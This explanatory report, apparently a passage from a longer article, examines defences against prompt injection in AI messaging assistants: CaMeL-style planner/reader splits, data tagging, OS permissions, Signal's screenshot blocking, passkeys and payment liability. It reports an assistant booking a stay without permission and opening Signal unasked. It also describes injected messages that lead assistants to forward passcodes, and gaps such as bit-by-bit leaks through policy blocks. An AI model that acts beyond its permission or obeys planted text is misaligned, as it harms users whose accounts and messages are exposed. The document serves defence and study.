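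Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer could let the assistant read messages only from trusted senders, give it no access to private data, or let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An assistant for private messages needs access to private data, so the second option won't work. Trusting only known senders is also risky, because friends forward other people's text and attackers take over friends' accounts. Limits on sending are therefore the most practical choice.

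These limits have to cover web requests as well as messages, since an assistant can leak a passcode by including it in a web address it opens. In another of Meta's examples, a travel assistant may open only addresses that came from trusted sources, not ones it wrote itself.

Meta warns that a design can follow the rule and still fail if the user blindly confirms a warning. The rule also does not cover false statements by the assistant, or mistakes that no attacker caused. Meta's own Muse, released about eleven months later, can read strangers' messages in notifications, see private chats and make bookings, so it needs supervision under the rule. The employee who said it booked an Airbnb stay without permission was describing a case where it acted unsupervised.

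Meta's rule lets an assistant switch from one pair of properties to another within a session, as long as an attacker still can't complete an attack. For example, an assistant could search the internet, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. But the rule applies regardless of which data affects which action. If an assistant reads every unread message, including some from strangers, and then answers one friend, it has all three properties when it replies, even if the strangers' messages don't affect the reply.

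### Splitting the planner from the reader

Makers can divide an assistant's work between two models. In Willison (2023), *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, a privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the program connecting the two models stores the summary under a name such as "$email-summary-1". The privileged model can use that name to instruct the program to display the summary, without reading the summary itself.

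This stops planted text from adding steps to the plan, but the text can still change the data the plan uses. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the address and send the document. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The assistant then sends the document to the attacker, even though the plan hasn't changed.

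Google DeepMind built CaMeL, published in 2025, to close this gap. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the tags. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a security policy. For example, an address extracted from an email counts as untrusted, so the interpreter won't send anything there unless the address is already on a trusted list or the user approves.

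*CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the two protections as complementary because separating the models guards against attacks on the plan, while the tags guard against attacks on the data. It criticises CaMeL's policies as "temporally local", meaning that they check each action separately and not the whole sequence.

The design could also improve privacy. The quarantined model's task is easier, so a small model on the user's own device could do it. The company that runs the planning model would then receive the user's request but not the messages.

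### One request, two assistants

Suppose a user says, "Summarise my unread messages and answer Anna's question about dinner." There are three unread messages. Anna asks whether Friday at seven still works, the user's bank has sent a sign-in code, and a message from an unknown number contains a planted instruction to forward any recent codes to that number.

An ordinary assistant fetches all three messages and adds them to its prompt. If the model follows the stranger's text, it may answer Anna correctly but also send the code to the stranger and leave both suspicious messages out of the summary. Training, a filter or a confirmation prompt might stop this, but the assistant still has the stranger's instructions, the code and the ability to send messages.

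In a CaMeL-style assistant, the planning model sees only the user's sentence. It might write this simplified program, in which `reader` is the quarantined model:

```
for message in get_unread_messages():
    show_user(reader("Summarise this", message))

anna = find_contact("Anna")
question = get_unread_messages(sender=anna)
day = reader("Which day is the dinner?", question)
plans = get_calendar(day)
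reply = reader("Answer the question", question, plans)
send_message(to=anna, text=reply)
```

The planner finishes the program before the assistant opens any messages. The stranger's text then reaches only the reader, which can return text but can't call a tool. The program has one sending step, which takes its recipient from the user's contacts. The stranger's text can't add another recipient to the finished program, which prevents the leak.

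The tags matter if the planner writes a less careful program. Suppose the program gives the reader all the unread messages when drafting Anna's reply. The stranger's text could then cause the reader to include the bank code. The program would not change, but the interpreter would detect from the tags that the reply used the bank's message, which Anna has no permission to read, and would block the reply or ask the user. This protection matters most when the recipient is a group that includes the attacker.

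The same check can get in the way of an honest reply. Even "Friday at seven is fine" draws on the user's calendar, which Anna can't normally read. Under a strict policy, the assistant has to ask the user before sending it, unless the user has already agreed to share their free times with friends.

The attacker can still influence the summary. The stranger might claim to be from the bank's fraud department, and the reader might repeat this as fact. Because the program summarises each message separately, the planted text can distort only that message's entry. If the reader received all the messages together, the text could make it leave out the bank's message or attribute a false statement to Anna.

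Even displaying such a combined summary could leak the code through an image's address, as in the SearchLeak attack. The assistant should therefore show summaries as plain text, or run the same checks before displaying them as it does before sending a message.

### What CaMeL costs

Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in simulated tasks such as banking, travel and work in Slack. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran the banking tasks with CaMeL's policy checks on and off, and also tested their own system, RANDORI. CaMeL's two models were still separate when the checks were off. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents another competing system, reports testing an adapted version of CaMeL on the full benchmark.

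| System and tasks | Tasks completed with no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, checks off, GPT-5.2, banking | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks on, GPT-5.2, banking | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks off, MiMo-v2.5, banking | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on, MiMo-v2.5, banking | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| RANDORI, GPT-5.2, banking | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL (adapted), full benchmark | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |

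The fixed plan stopped most of the attacks. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairings, the attack needed an action that the user's task would never include. The policy checks stopped the few remaining attacks but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half. The attack results for CaMeL count only runs that finished, and the 48 banking runs repeat 16 different tasks, so the exact completion rates are uncertain.

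The Slack tasks are closer to private messaging. Garby and colleagues cite a test in which CaMeL completed only 7 of 21 with its checks on. TypeGuard, a similar system, completed 15 with its checks off and 8 with them on. TypeGuard's developers said many of the tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". A user who asks an assistant to read one person's message and tell another person about it is asking for such a flow.

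RANDORI recovers some of these tasks by letting the planner approve certain uses of untrusted data before it has read any. This creates a risk when the user wants the assistant to follow instructions in a document. In both successful attacks on RANDORI, the user asked it to make a payment described in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Garby and colleagues regard this as a limit of data tracking in general, because the assistant did what the user asked. A request such as "Do whatever Anna's message says" would be just as hard to protect.

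CaMeL also needs more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, for the median task on AgentDojo, it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended assistant. The paper's own text filter used 0.51 times the input and 2.67 times the output, with similar or better reported security on the benchmark, but a good score there doesn't give a filter CaMeL's guarantee. *ToolFence* (2026) also found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters. A few extra seconds may be acceptable for a daily summary but annoying in a live chat.

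### Data tracking in 2026

CaMeL's guarantee covers only the data flows it tracks, and Garby and colleagues found some that it misses. For example, a program might change a variable only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that line, so CaMeL doesn't tag the variable as secret, even though its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high. In another case, CaMeL retried a blocked program outside the part of the system that tracks data. Whether a policy blocks each attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. A six-digit passcode would take about 20 answers, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

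They also found that inserting untrusted text into a longer text could make CaMeL treat it as trusted. A messaging assistant inserts text this way whenever it quotes someone in a reply. Developers can fix such errors. RANDORI runs on an interpreter with a computer-checked proof of its security properties, but the proof assumes that the developers labelled each source of data correctly.

A defense can also fail when assistants pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent pasted the result into its request to a third agent, whose planner treated the whole request as trusted. The third agent messaged Julie but also emailed the data to an outside address.

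A proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, passes instructions and data between agents separately. On its developers' benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% rate suggests that the gap left by protecting each agent separately rarely mattered in these tests, but an attacker who knew about it could target it. The added protection made the agents somewhat less useful, though not by much with the strongest models.

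Other researchers are trying to make the checks less disruptive. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes GAAP, a system that reports a blocked action as an error and lets the rest of the program continue. *APPA* (2026) looks for permitted ways to finish a task after a block. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), GAAP also keeps a record of what it has disclosed across tasks, which could help against an attacker who tries to extract a secret in pieces.

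*SPIDES* (2026) tries to reduce approval prompts in browsers. For tools that only send data out, it allows an action if no untrusted text could have influenced the action, or if the recipient is already allowed to see the data. It asks the user only when neither is true. A messaging assistant that applied this rule could reply to Anna using only her own message without asking the user, but would have to ask before including anything from the bank.

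*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that the extra computing needed for data tracking limits its use in assistants that have to respond quickly.

### Simpler limits for messaging

A maker can get some of CaMeL's protection without building the full system. For the dinner request, it could use two sessions. One would read and summarise all the unread messages but have no way to send anything. The other would read only Anna's chat and could write only to her. The stranger's text would never reach the session that can send, as long as the program didn't pass the summary to that session.

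Ordinary code has to enforce the limit on which messages an assistant can read. If a user asks about Anna's chat, telling the model to look only there isn't enough if its tool returns the whole inbox. OpenAI lets enterprise administrators restrict a tool's inputs, for example so that an email search covers only approved senders. A personal assistant could set a similar restriction automatically whenever the user names a chat.

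Code can also restrict who receives a message. OpenAI's administrators can limit outgoing email to approved domains, and the model can read the rule in advance and explain it to the user. A messaging assistant needs a narrower limit, because a long list of approved contacts could include the attacker. It could take the recipient from each of the user's requests, so that "answer Anna" allows one message to Anna's saved number. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised. Letting an assistant use the Messages app therefore doesn't authorise it to text everyone in it. Restricting the recipient doesn't control the content, however, so a reply to Anna could still contain private information.

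Passcodes are easier to protect, because an assistant rarely needs the digits. Before a message reaches the model, ordinary software could replace any short number near words such as "code" or "verification" with "[code hidden]". The user could still read the code in the messaging app. OpenAI similarly keeps its own access tokens out of the model's input, so an attacker has little chance of extracting them with planted text.

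*AOHP* (2026) describes a broader version for Android, which its developers tested with OpenClaw. The system replaces sensitive data with references before the agent sees it, tracks the data as the agent works with it, and checks the data again before it is displayed, stored or sent. An assistant built this way could in principle enter a code on the right website without the model reading the code.

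A simple filter for hiding passcodes would miss those in pictures or unfamiliar languages, and might hide a restaurant booking number by mistake. It also has to recognise sign-in and reset links, which can be as valuable as passcodes. The maker must apply the filter to every route to the messages, including notifications and screenshots, and must prevent scripts from reading the inbox directly. A maker can still let the filter hide too much, because losing a few seconds to a wrongly hidden booking number is much less serious than losing an account to a leaked code.

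Makers can also let the assistant write drafts but not send them. The user then opens the draft in the messaging app, sees the recipient in the usual place, and presses send. This adds a step to every message and doesn't guarantee that the user will read the draft. The program also has to keep untrusted links out of drafts, because some apps fetch link previews before the user sends the message.

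If the assistant sends messages itself, ordinary code should build the approval dialog from the finished tool call, for the reasons given earlier. Codex already supports "hooks", scripts that run at fixed moments such as before a tool call or when the assistant asks for permission. Data tracking could also show that a draft contains text from the bank's message or from an unknown number, which the tool call alone can't show, so the user would know where to look for a problem.

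### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

In February 2026, OpenAI released an optional setting that removes several ways for data to leave ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as a tool for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives, and says most users don't need it. OpenAI first offered it to organisations and began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June.

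According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits ChatGPT's browsing to saved copies of web pages, which stops it from sending data out in a live web request. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers. Agent mode and deep research (a tool for longer investigations) are off, and ChatGPT can't download files or let code in its Canvas editor use the network. On personal accounts, ChatGPT also can't get live access to outside services, or use connected apps to change or send something, when doing so conflicts with the setting's protections.

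Planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers when ChatGPT's lockdown mode is on. OpenAI says the mode can't guarantee that data won't leak, because connected apps, unexpected combinations of features or new techniques may still let data out. In managed workspaces, it doesn't automatically turn off every app. OpenAI advises administrators to avoid actions whose effects an attacker might see, which would include posting to a group chat with strangers in it. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* and Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* report that Check Point Research found a way to bypass the mode and that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026.

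Lockdown Mode may do little for people who use the Messages plugin. The plugin works in Codex, and Lockdown Mode doesn't affect Codex's network access. It is also unclear whether the block on sending through apps covers the plugin. A user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, so someone who wants help with messages may remove the protection just when they need it.

### How much usefulness is worth giving up?

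Makers argue that strict limits take away what people want from an assistant. Meta says its Rule of Two will be hard to apply to some of the most popular uses, such as background tasks, where asking for approval would be disruptive or ineffective. OpenAI describes Lockdown Mode as trading features for security. CaMeL's benchmark results support the makers' concern, since few people would keep an assistant that failed at most of its tasks.

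Willison argues that a filter which usually works is not a security boundary, because attackers can keep trying. He also worries that layers of partial defences create a false sense of security. The research he describes in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) proposes designs that openly trade flexibility for security by preventing agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks.

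But CaMeL still has a usability problem. Someone has to write and maintain its policies, and its developers acknowledge that this burdens users and that repeated approval requests could tire them. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies. Makers would need to supply good defaults, because few people will write rules about who may learn what from their calendar.

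For private messages, Willison has the better argument about sending and passcodes. Most requests to send a text already name the recipient, so fixing the recipient in code would make the assistant only slightly less useful, and few users need a model to read their bank codes. The makers' objection is stronger for open-ended requests such as "deal with my messages while I'm away", where the assistant has to decide whom to answer and what to say. The assistant could still do much of this by drafting replies for the user to send later. Filters and training would still help with summaries, where planted text can mislead the user even if the assistant can't send anything.

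## What can phone systems, messaging apps, code senders and users do?

Operating systems, messaging apps and services that send passcodes can reduce the damage from prompt injection even if assistant makers change nothing. An assistant can read only what the phone or computer lets it read, and it can leak a passcode only if a service sends one. Users have less power, but they choose which permissions to grant and often how they sign in.

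### Android's protection for passcodes

Google designed its passcode protections to stop malicious apps from stealing codes. Since Android 15, released in 2024, Android has removed one-time passcodes from the notifications that most other apps can read, with exceptions such as companion apps for smartwatches. An ordinary app with notification access, like Muse, should therefore see that a bank has sent a message but not the code. Android can only remove codes it recognises, and it may miss an unusual one. It doesn't remove other message text, so the app can still read private conversations and planted instructions.

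An app with permission to read text messages can get a code without seeing the notification. Android 17, the 2026 version, makes most such apps wait three hours for a text that contains a code. According to Android Developers' *Behavior changes*, the system doesn't alert these apps to the message during that time and hides it from their searches of stored texts. Under NIST's rules, a texted sign-in code expires within ten minutes, so it has expired by the time the app gets it.

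The number of apps that have to wait depends on how the service formats its text message. The service can include a short string that identifies its own app (the SMS Retriever format) or the address of its website (the WebOTP format).

| Kind of text | What it identifies | Which apps have to wait |
|---|---|---|
| SMS Retriever | One app | Most apps, even before Android 17 |
| WebOTP | One website | Most apps on Android 17 |
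| Ordinary text with a code | Nothing | Most apps built for Android 17 or later |

An app built for an older version of Android can still read an ordinary text immediately. The WebOTP delay applies to apps built for any version, according to Android Developers' *Изменения поведения*, and only apps associated with the website named in the text can read the code at once. A bank can therefore protect more of its customers just by switching its texts to the WebOTP format. The protection may already be wider than this documentation suggests, since Jetstream reported in May 2026 that Google was also rolling it out beyond Android 17.

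The phone's default assistant appears to be exempt from the delay. Google's documentation exempts the "default SMS assistant app", which is an ambiguous term, but Help Net Security's *What's new in Android 17* lists digital assistants among the exempt apps. A comment in a copy of Android's source code kept by e Foundation, which develops its own version of the system, says the default assistant can read SMS Retriever messages immediately if it has permission to read texts.

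This is a large gap, because many people will ask the default assistant to catch them up on messages. The exemption makes the assistant more useful to drivers, who can have new texts read aloud. But Google could remove the digits from a message before giving it to the assistant, as it already does for other apps that read notifications.

The delay also doesn't cover codes sent by email or codes that an app reads from the screen once the user opens the message. Android Developers says that Android 17 also stops most apps from accessing end-to-end encrypted messages.

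### Apple's new Mac permissions

In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, noticed that Meta's Muse app could access the messages on his Mac, although he thought he had refused permission. Meta said he must have granted it. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* reports that Apple then warned that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that users didn't fully understand. Apple announced new controls on 16 November in a test version of macOS 27.3. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* gives December as the expected month for the public release.

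In macOS 27.2, one setting lets an app send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps. Apple is splitting it into two permissions, Accessibility for assistive tools and System & App Protection Override for programs that automate tasks. Users can limit the second to particular apps, such as letting an agent work with Mail but not Messages, or require a program to request permission each time it needs access. A menu bar indicator shows when one app is controlling another.

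These controls could stop an agent from opening a messaging app that the user never meant to include, as Muse did when it opened Signal on a laptop. They don't stop injection inside an app the user has allowed. An agent limited to Mail can still read an emailed code and send it to someone.

Permissions that users granted before the update also remain in force, so people who already have an assistant installed gain nothing until they review its settings. Early testers complained that they couldn't dismiss the indicator, and one called it "super annoying" for window managers and other apps they had already approved, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). If the indicator is on all day for a harmless program, the user probably won't notice when an assistant is also controlling Messages.

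Apple is keeping Full Disk Access but adding a blunter warning. The warning says the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the app, and lists what the app could do, such as read, change, delete and export everything. It also encourages users to share specific folders instead of the whole disk.

IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* reported that an earlier test version contained an unfinished folder-by-folder permission, but that it was unclear whether it could cover the folder with the Messages database. If it can, it will let users give an assistant access to their messages without exposing their mail and browsing history. The assistant could still read every conversation, even if the user wanted help with only one, because the operating system grants access to whole files and Messages keeps all conversations in one database.

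Only the Messages app could separate the chats, by showing a list of them and passing on the one the user picks. Android 17 has a similar picker for contacts, which gives an app contacts without permission to read the whole address book.

### Signal's measures of 20 November

Two days after Reuters published its tests of Muse, Signal announced that it would restrict how AI assistants capture its chats. It mainly targeted the assistants built into phones, Apple's Siri AI and Google's Gemini, which can read the screen to answer questions about it. On iPhones with iOS 27, Signal now blocks screenshots inside the app by default. A screenshot taken for Help Net Security's *Signal blocks AI assistants from peeking at your private messages* showed only Signal's logo on a white background.

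On Android, Signal blocks screen capture only after it detects an assistant trying to read the screen. According to Infosecurity Magazine, on many makers' phones, an app that has already disabled screenshots can't reliably tell when someone tries to take one. Signal decided that blocking screenshots all the time would make the app worse to use. Its approach relies on recognising the assistant, and Signal admits that it can't cover every version of Android.

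Where the block works, the assistant can't read private chats or a stranger's planted instructions on Signal's screen. This protection against injection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because the text never reaches the model.

But the update doesn't block either route Muse used in Reuters' tests. The screen setting doesn't affect notifications on Android, and Signal has no reliable way to block screenshots on the Mac. Signal says Apple's protections against continuous screen recording don't apply to single screenshots, and the remaining tools work only for streaming and copy-protected media, according to TechRadar's *Signal can now block AI agents out of your private chats*. Signal advises Mac users to add its app to the Excluded Apps list in the Siri settings, but that list restricts Siri AI, not Muse.

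Signal describes blocking screenshots as an incomplete remedy that doesn't address "other more sneaky ways" of reaching data, such as reading files stored on the device. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* adds that the setting can't protect a conversation if either person has turned it off.

Signal wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to provide a documented way for apps to refuse AI access to their screens, files, notifications and other system features. Existing controls are not specific enough. On some Android devices, a feature called Content Capture lets on-device AI analyse what apps display. Apps built for Android 17 can no longer turn off Content Capture alone. Android Developers tells app developers to use a setting called FLAG_SECURE instead, which also prevents users from taking screenshots.

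Signal made the same trade-off in 2025 to block Recall, a Windows feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and makes the text searchable. Silicon UK's *Signal Desktop Blocks Microsoft Recall Screenshots* reported that Signal used a tool meant for copy-protected media. Signal warned then that it would stop supporting platforms that no longer provided a suitable foundation for private apps. It now says it is talking to Google and Apple and is "cautiously optimistic" about some of the system makers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has welcomed the new defaults and called for clearer ways to keep AI tools out, Shivam reported.

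### What users lose

Signal's block can stop users from getting an assistant's help with their messages. They can turn the block off or, on an iPhone, pause it for ten minutes. Signal warns them that this exposes their contacts' messages as well as their own.

Since October 2026, iPhone users have been able to exclude any app from Siri AI. BGR's *You Can Now Choose Which Apps Siri AI Can Access* describes the drawbacks. Excluding WhatsApp may stop the user from sending a WhatsApp message by voice or asking about a chat on the screen, and Siri may leave the app out of searches. A user who wants to dictate messages but not have old ones searched may therefore have to allow both or neither.

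These restrictions can cause more difficulty for disabled people. Signal admitted that its Windows setting involved usability trade-offs. It said the setting wouldn't affect accessibility software on the other person's computer, which implies that it might affect such software on the user's own. A blind person may rely on software that reads the whole screen. That software needs the same accessibility permission that Signal says agents can exploit "as a skeleton key".

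Apple tries to separate the two uses by letting developers of assistive tools apply for an entitlement, a special permission that keeps the old behaviour for new installations. Known apps keep the old behaviour automatically for now. Apple will have to decide which AI products qualify, which will be hard because an AI assistant that reads out messages and types replies may be just what a blind user needs. The entitlement also won't make any of these products resistant to planted text.

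### The platforms' case

Google argues that it and phone makers should keep the power to approve which assistants get deep access and to revoke that access. The European Commission wants Android to open powerful features to other companies' assistants under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026) sets out the objections of Google's Android security team. The team says the final measures would let any app read on-screen content without passing a qualification process, and would let users bypass that process for features such as screen automation. It expects scammers to talk users into bypassing it, and also cites the risk of indirect prompt injection.

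Google has a commercial interest here, since the measures would help Gemini's competitors. Its point about scammers is still good, because a fraudster could ask a victim to use a bypass meant for experts. Vetting is a weaker defence against injection. It can exclude dishonest or careless developers, but SafeBreach's planted notifications worked on Google's own assistant. This supports limits on every assistant, including the default one that Android exempts from the passcode delay. In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google promises that users can turn off all or part of an AI feature, and that Gemini connects to Autofill only if the user opts in.

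Apple's case rests partly on Private Cloud Compute, a system it introduced in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for the user's device. Apple says the servers use the data only to answer the request and don't keep it afterwards, and that even its own staff can't access it. It publishes the server software for researchers to inspect, and the user's device sends data only to servers running published software. This is a stronger assurance than an ordinary privacy policy because outsiders can check much of it.

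Signal replies that such systems, known as confidential computing, still let the AI provider decide how much privacy people get. Neither these systems nor running the model on the user's own device prevents prompt injection.

### Why a passkey leaves nothing to relay

Services can avoid having to hide codes by replacing them with passkeys or security keys. A passkey is a pair of linked numbers, called keys, that the user's device or password manager creates for one website. The website stores the public key, which a thief can't use to sign in. The private key stays on the device or in the password manager, and the user never sees or types it. A security key is a small USB or wireless device that works the same way but keeps the private key in its own hardware.

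In the relay attack described earlier, the attacker starts a sign-in and the victim's assistant forwards the code. With a passkey, the same attempt goes like this:

1. The attacker opens the real website and enters the victim's username.
2. The website sends a challenge, a long random number that works only once, to the attacker's browser. It sends nothing to the victim's phone number or inbox.
3. The website will accept only a reply signed with the victim's private key, which the attacker doesn't have.
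4. The attacker tells the victim's assistant to find the key. The assistant can search every message without success, because the key isn't in any of them and the phone never displays it.
5. The attacker sends the victim to a fake website and passes on the challenge from there. The victim's browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the fake address and finds none. The signed reply would also include the fake address, so the real website would reject it.

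The device also normally asks for a fingerprint, face scan or PIN before it signs. Users should refuse this request if they aren't signing in to anything.

NIST's current rules for federal agencies, SP 800-63B-4, restrict sign-in codes sent by text and forbid those sent by email. They also define three levels of assurance. At the middle level, services must offer at least one sign-in method that resists phishing, such as a passkey, and at the highest level they must require one. A passkey that syncs between devices meets the middle level but not the highest, which requires a private key that can't be copied off the device.

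A passkey helps much less if the service also accepts a weaker login or reset method. If a bank offers passkeys but still resets accounts with an emailed code, an attacker can ignore the passkey and ask for a reset. Zenity's researchers took over accounts through emailed codes and links, without needing the existing password. Ending emailed resets makes it more likely that customers who lose their phones will be locked out. Services can reduce this risk by encouraging customers to register a second passkey or a spare security key.

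### Inside a logged-in session

Passkeys don't restrict an assistant already working in the user's account. After the user signs in, the website gives the browser a session cookie, a temporary token that the site accepts in place of another sign-in. An assistant operating that browser uses the same cookie. When Atlas messaged a user's WhatsApp contacts, the user was already logged in, so a stronger sign-in method would not have stopped the messages.

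Websites can limit this by asking for the passkey again before a serious action, such as changing the recovery email, linking a new device or exporting all the user's data. The assistant can fill in the form but can't supply the fingerprint that unlocks the passkey. Repeating the check doesn't suit ordinary messages, because few people would scan a finger for every text.

### Codes tied to one payment

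EU rules require "dynamic linking" for most online payments. The bank must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the code it issues works only for that amount and payee.

An attacker who obtains the code for a customer's €40 payment to a bookshop can't use it to send €900 to another account. But if the attacker starts the €900 payment with a stolen card number, the bank will issue a valid code for that payment. If the customer's assistant forwards that code, the attacker can complete the theft.

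Banks can let customers approve payments in the bank's own app, so there is no code for an assistant to forward. The app shows the amount and payee, and the customer approves with a fingerprint. The customer can still approve a fraudulent payment without reading the details.

### What users can do

The most useful steps for someone who wants to keep using an assistant, roughly in order, are:

1. Move important accounts from texted and emailed codes to passkeys or security keys. Email comes first, because an attacker who controls it can reset many other accounts. Remove texts and email as recovery methods where the service allows this, after setting up a spare passkey. If a service doesn't support passkeys, an authenticator app at least keeps the codes out of the inbox.
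2. Approve each message separately, and check the recipient as well as the text. Proton also recommends keeping persistent approval off in ChatGPT's Messages plugin.
3. Never give standing approval to a group chat or a stranger. An attacker in the chat could read whatever the assistant posts there.
4. Give the assistant read access without sending if it only needs to summarise. It then can't message the user's contacts, though planted text can still distort the summary and data may leave through a web address.
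5. Hide message text in notifications, using the messaging app's own settings. A lock-screen setting may hide the text only from someone looking at the phone, while other apps still receive it. In Signal, hiding the text also closes the route Muse used on Android.
6. Revoke access when the task is finished. Proton advises turning off Full Disk Access whenever the Messages plugin isn't in use. An assistant without the permission can't open the message database, even if planted text from another source misleads it.

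The first step also protects against ordinary phishing, so it helps even people who never connect an assistant. The second depends on the user paying attention, and the studies of approval prompts give little reason to expect that after many harmless requests.

### Who bears the loss?

No known court ruling or regulator's guidance deals with money stolen because an AI assistant disclosed a code. General payment law would therefore apply, and it differs from place to place.

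In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. When someone steals a card or other means of access, the regulation generally limits the customer's loss to $50 if they tell the bank within two business days of learning of the theft, and to $500 if they take longer. The loss can be larger if they ignore a bank statement for more than 60 days. The official commentary counts a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtained the means of access through fraud, and it bars banks from making customers pay more because they were negligent. So a customer whose assistant forwarded a code to a thief would seem to have a good case.

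The customer's position is weaker if planted text makes the assistant send the payment itself. Regulation E doesn't protect customers against transfers by someone they gave the means of access to, unless they have told the bank that the person may no longer use it. This rule applies, for example, to a relative who borrows a debit card and spends too much. A bank might argue that it also applies to an assistant, although an assistant isn't a person and the customer never wanted the payment.

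The EU's second Payment Services Directive usually limits the customer's share of the loss to €50. But customers bear the whole loss if they were grossly negligent in protecting their security details, and the bank has to provide evidence of that negligence. A bank could argue that connecting an assistant to an inbox full of codes was grossly negligent. The customer could reply that millions of people use such assistants as their makers intended. Apple's new warning might help the bank, because the customer would have clicked past a statement that the Mac couldn't protect their data.

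Meta's terms make users responsible for what its agent does, but those terms are between Meta and the user, so they don't change what a bank owes its customer. Payment law covers only money, so someone who loses a social media account, or whose private conversations reach a stranger, would have to rely on other law, such as data protection or consumer law, to recover anything.
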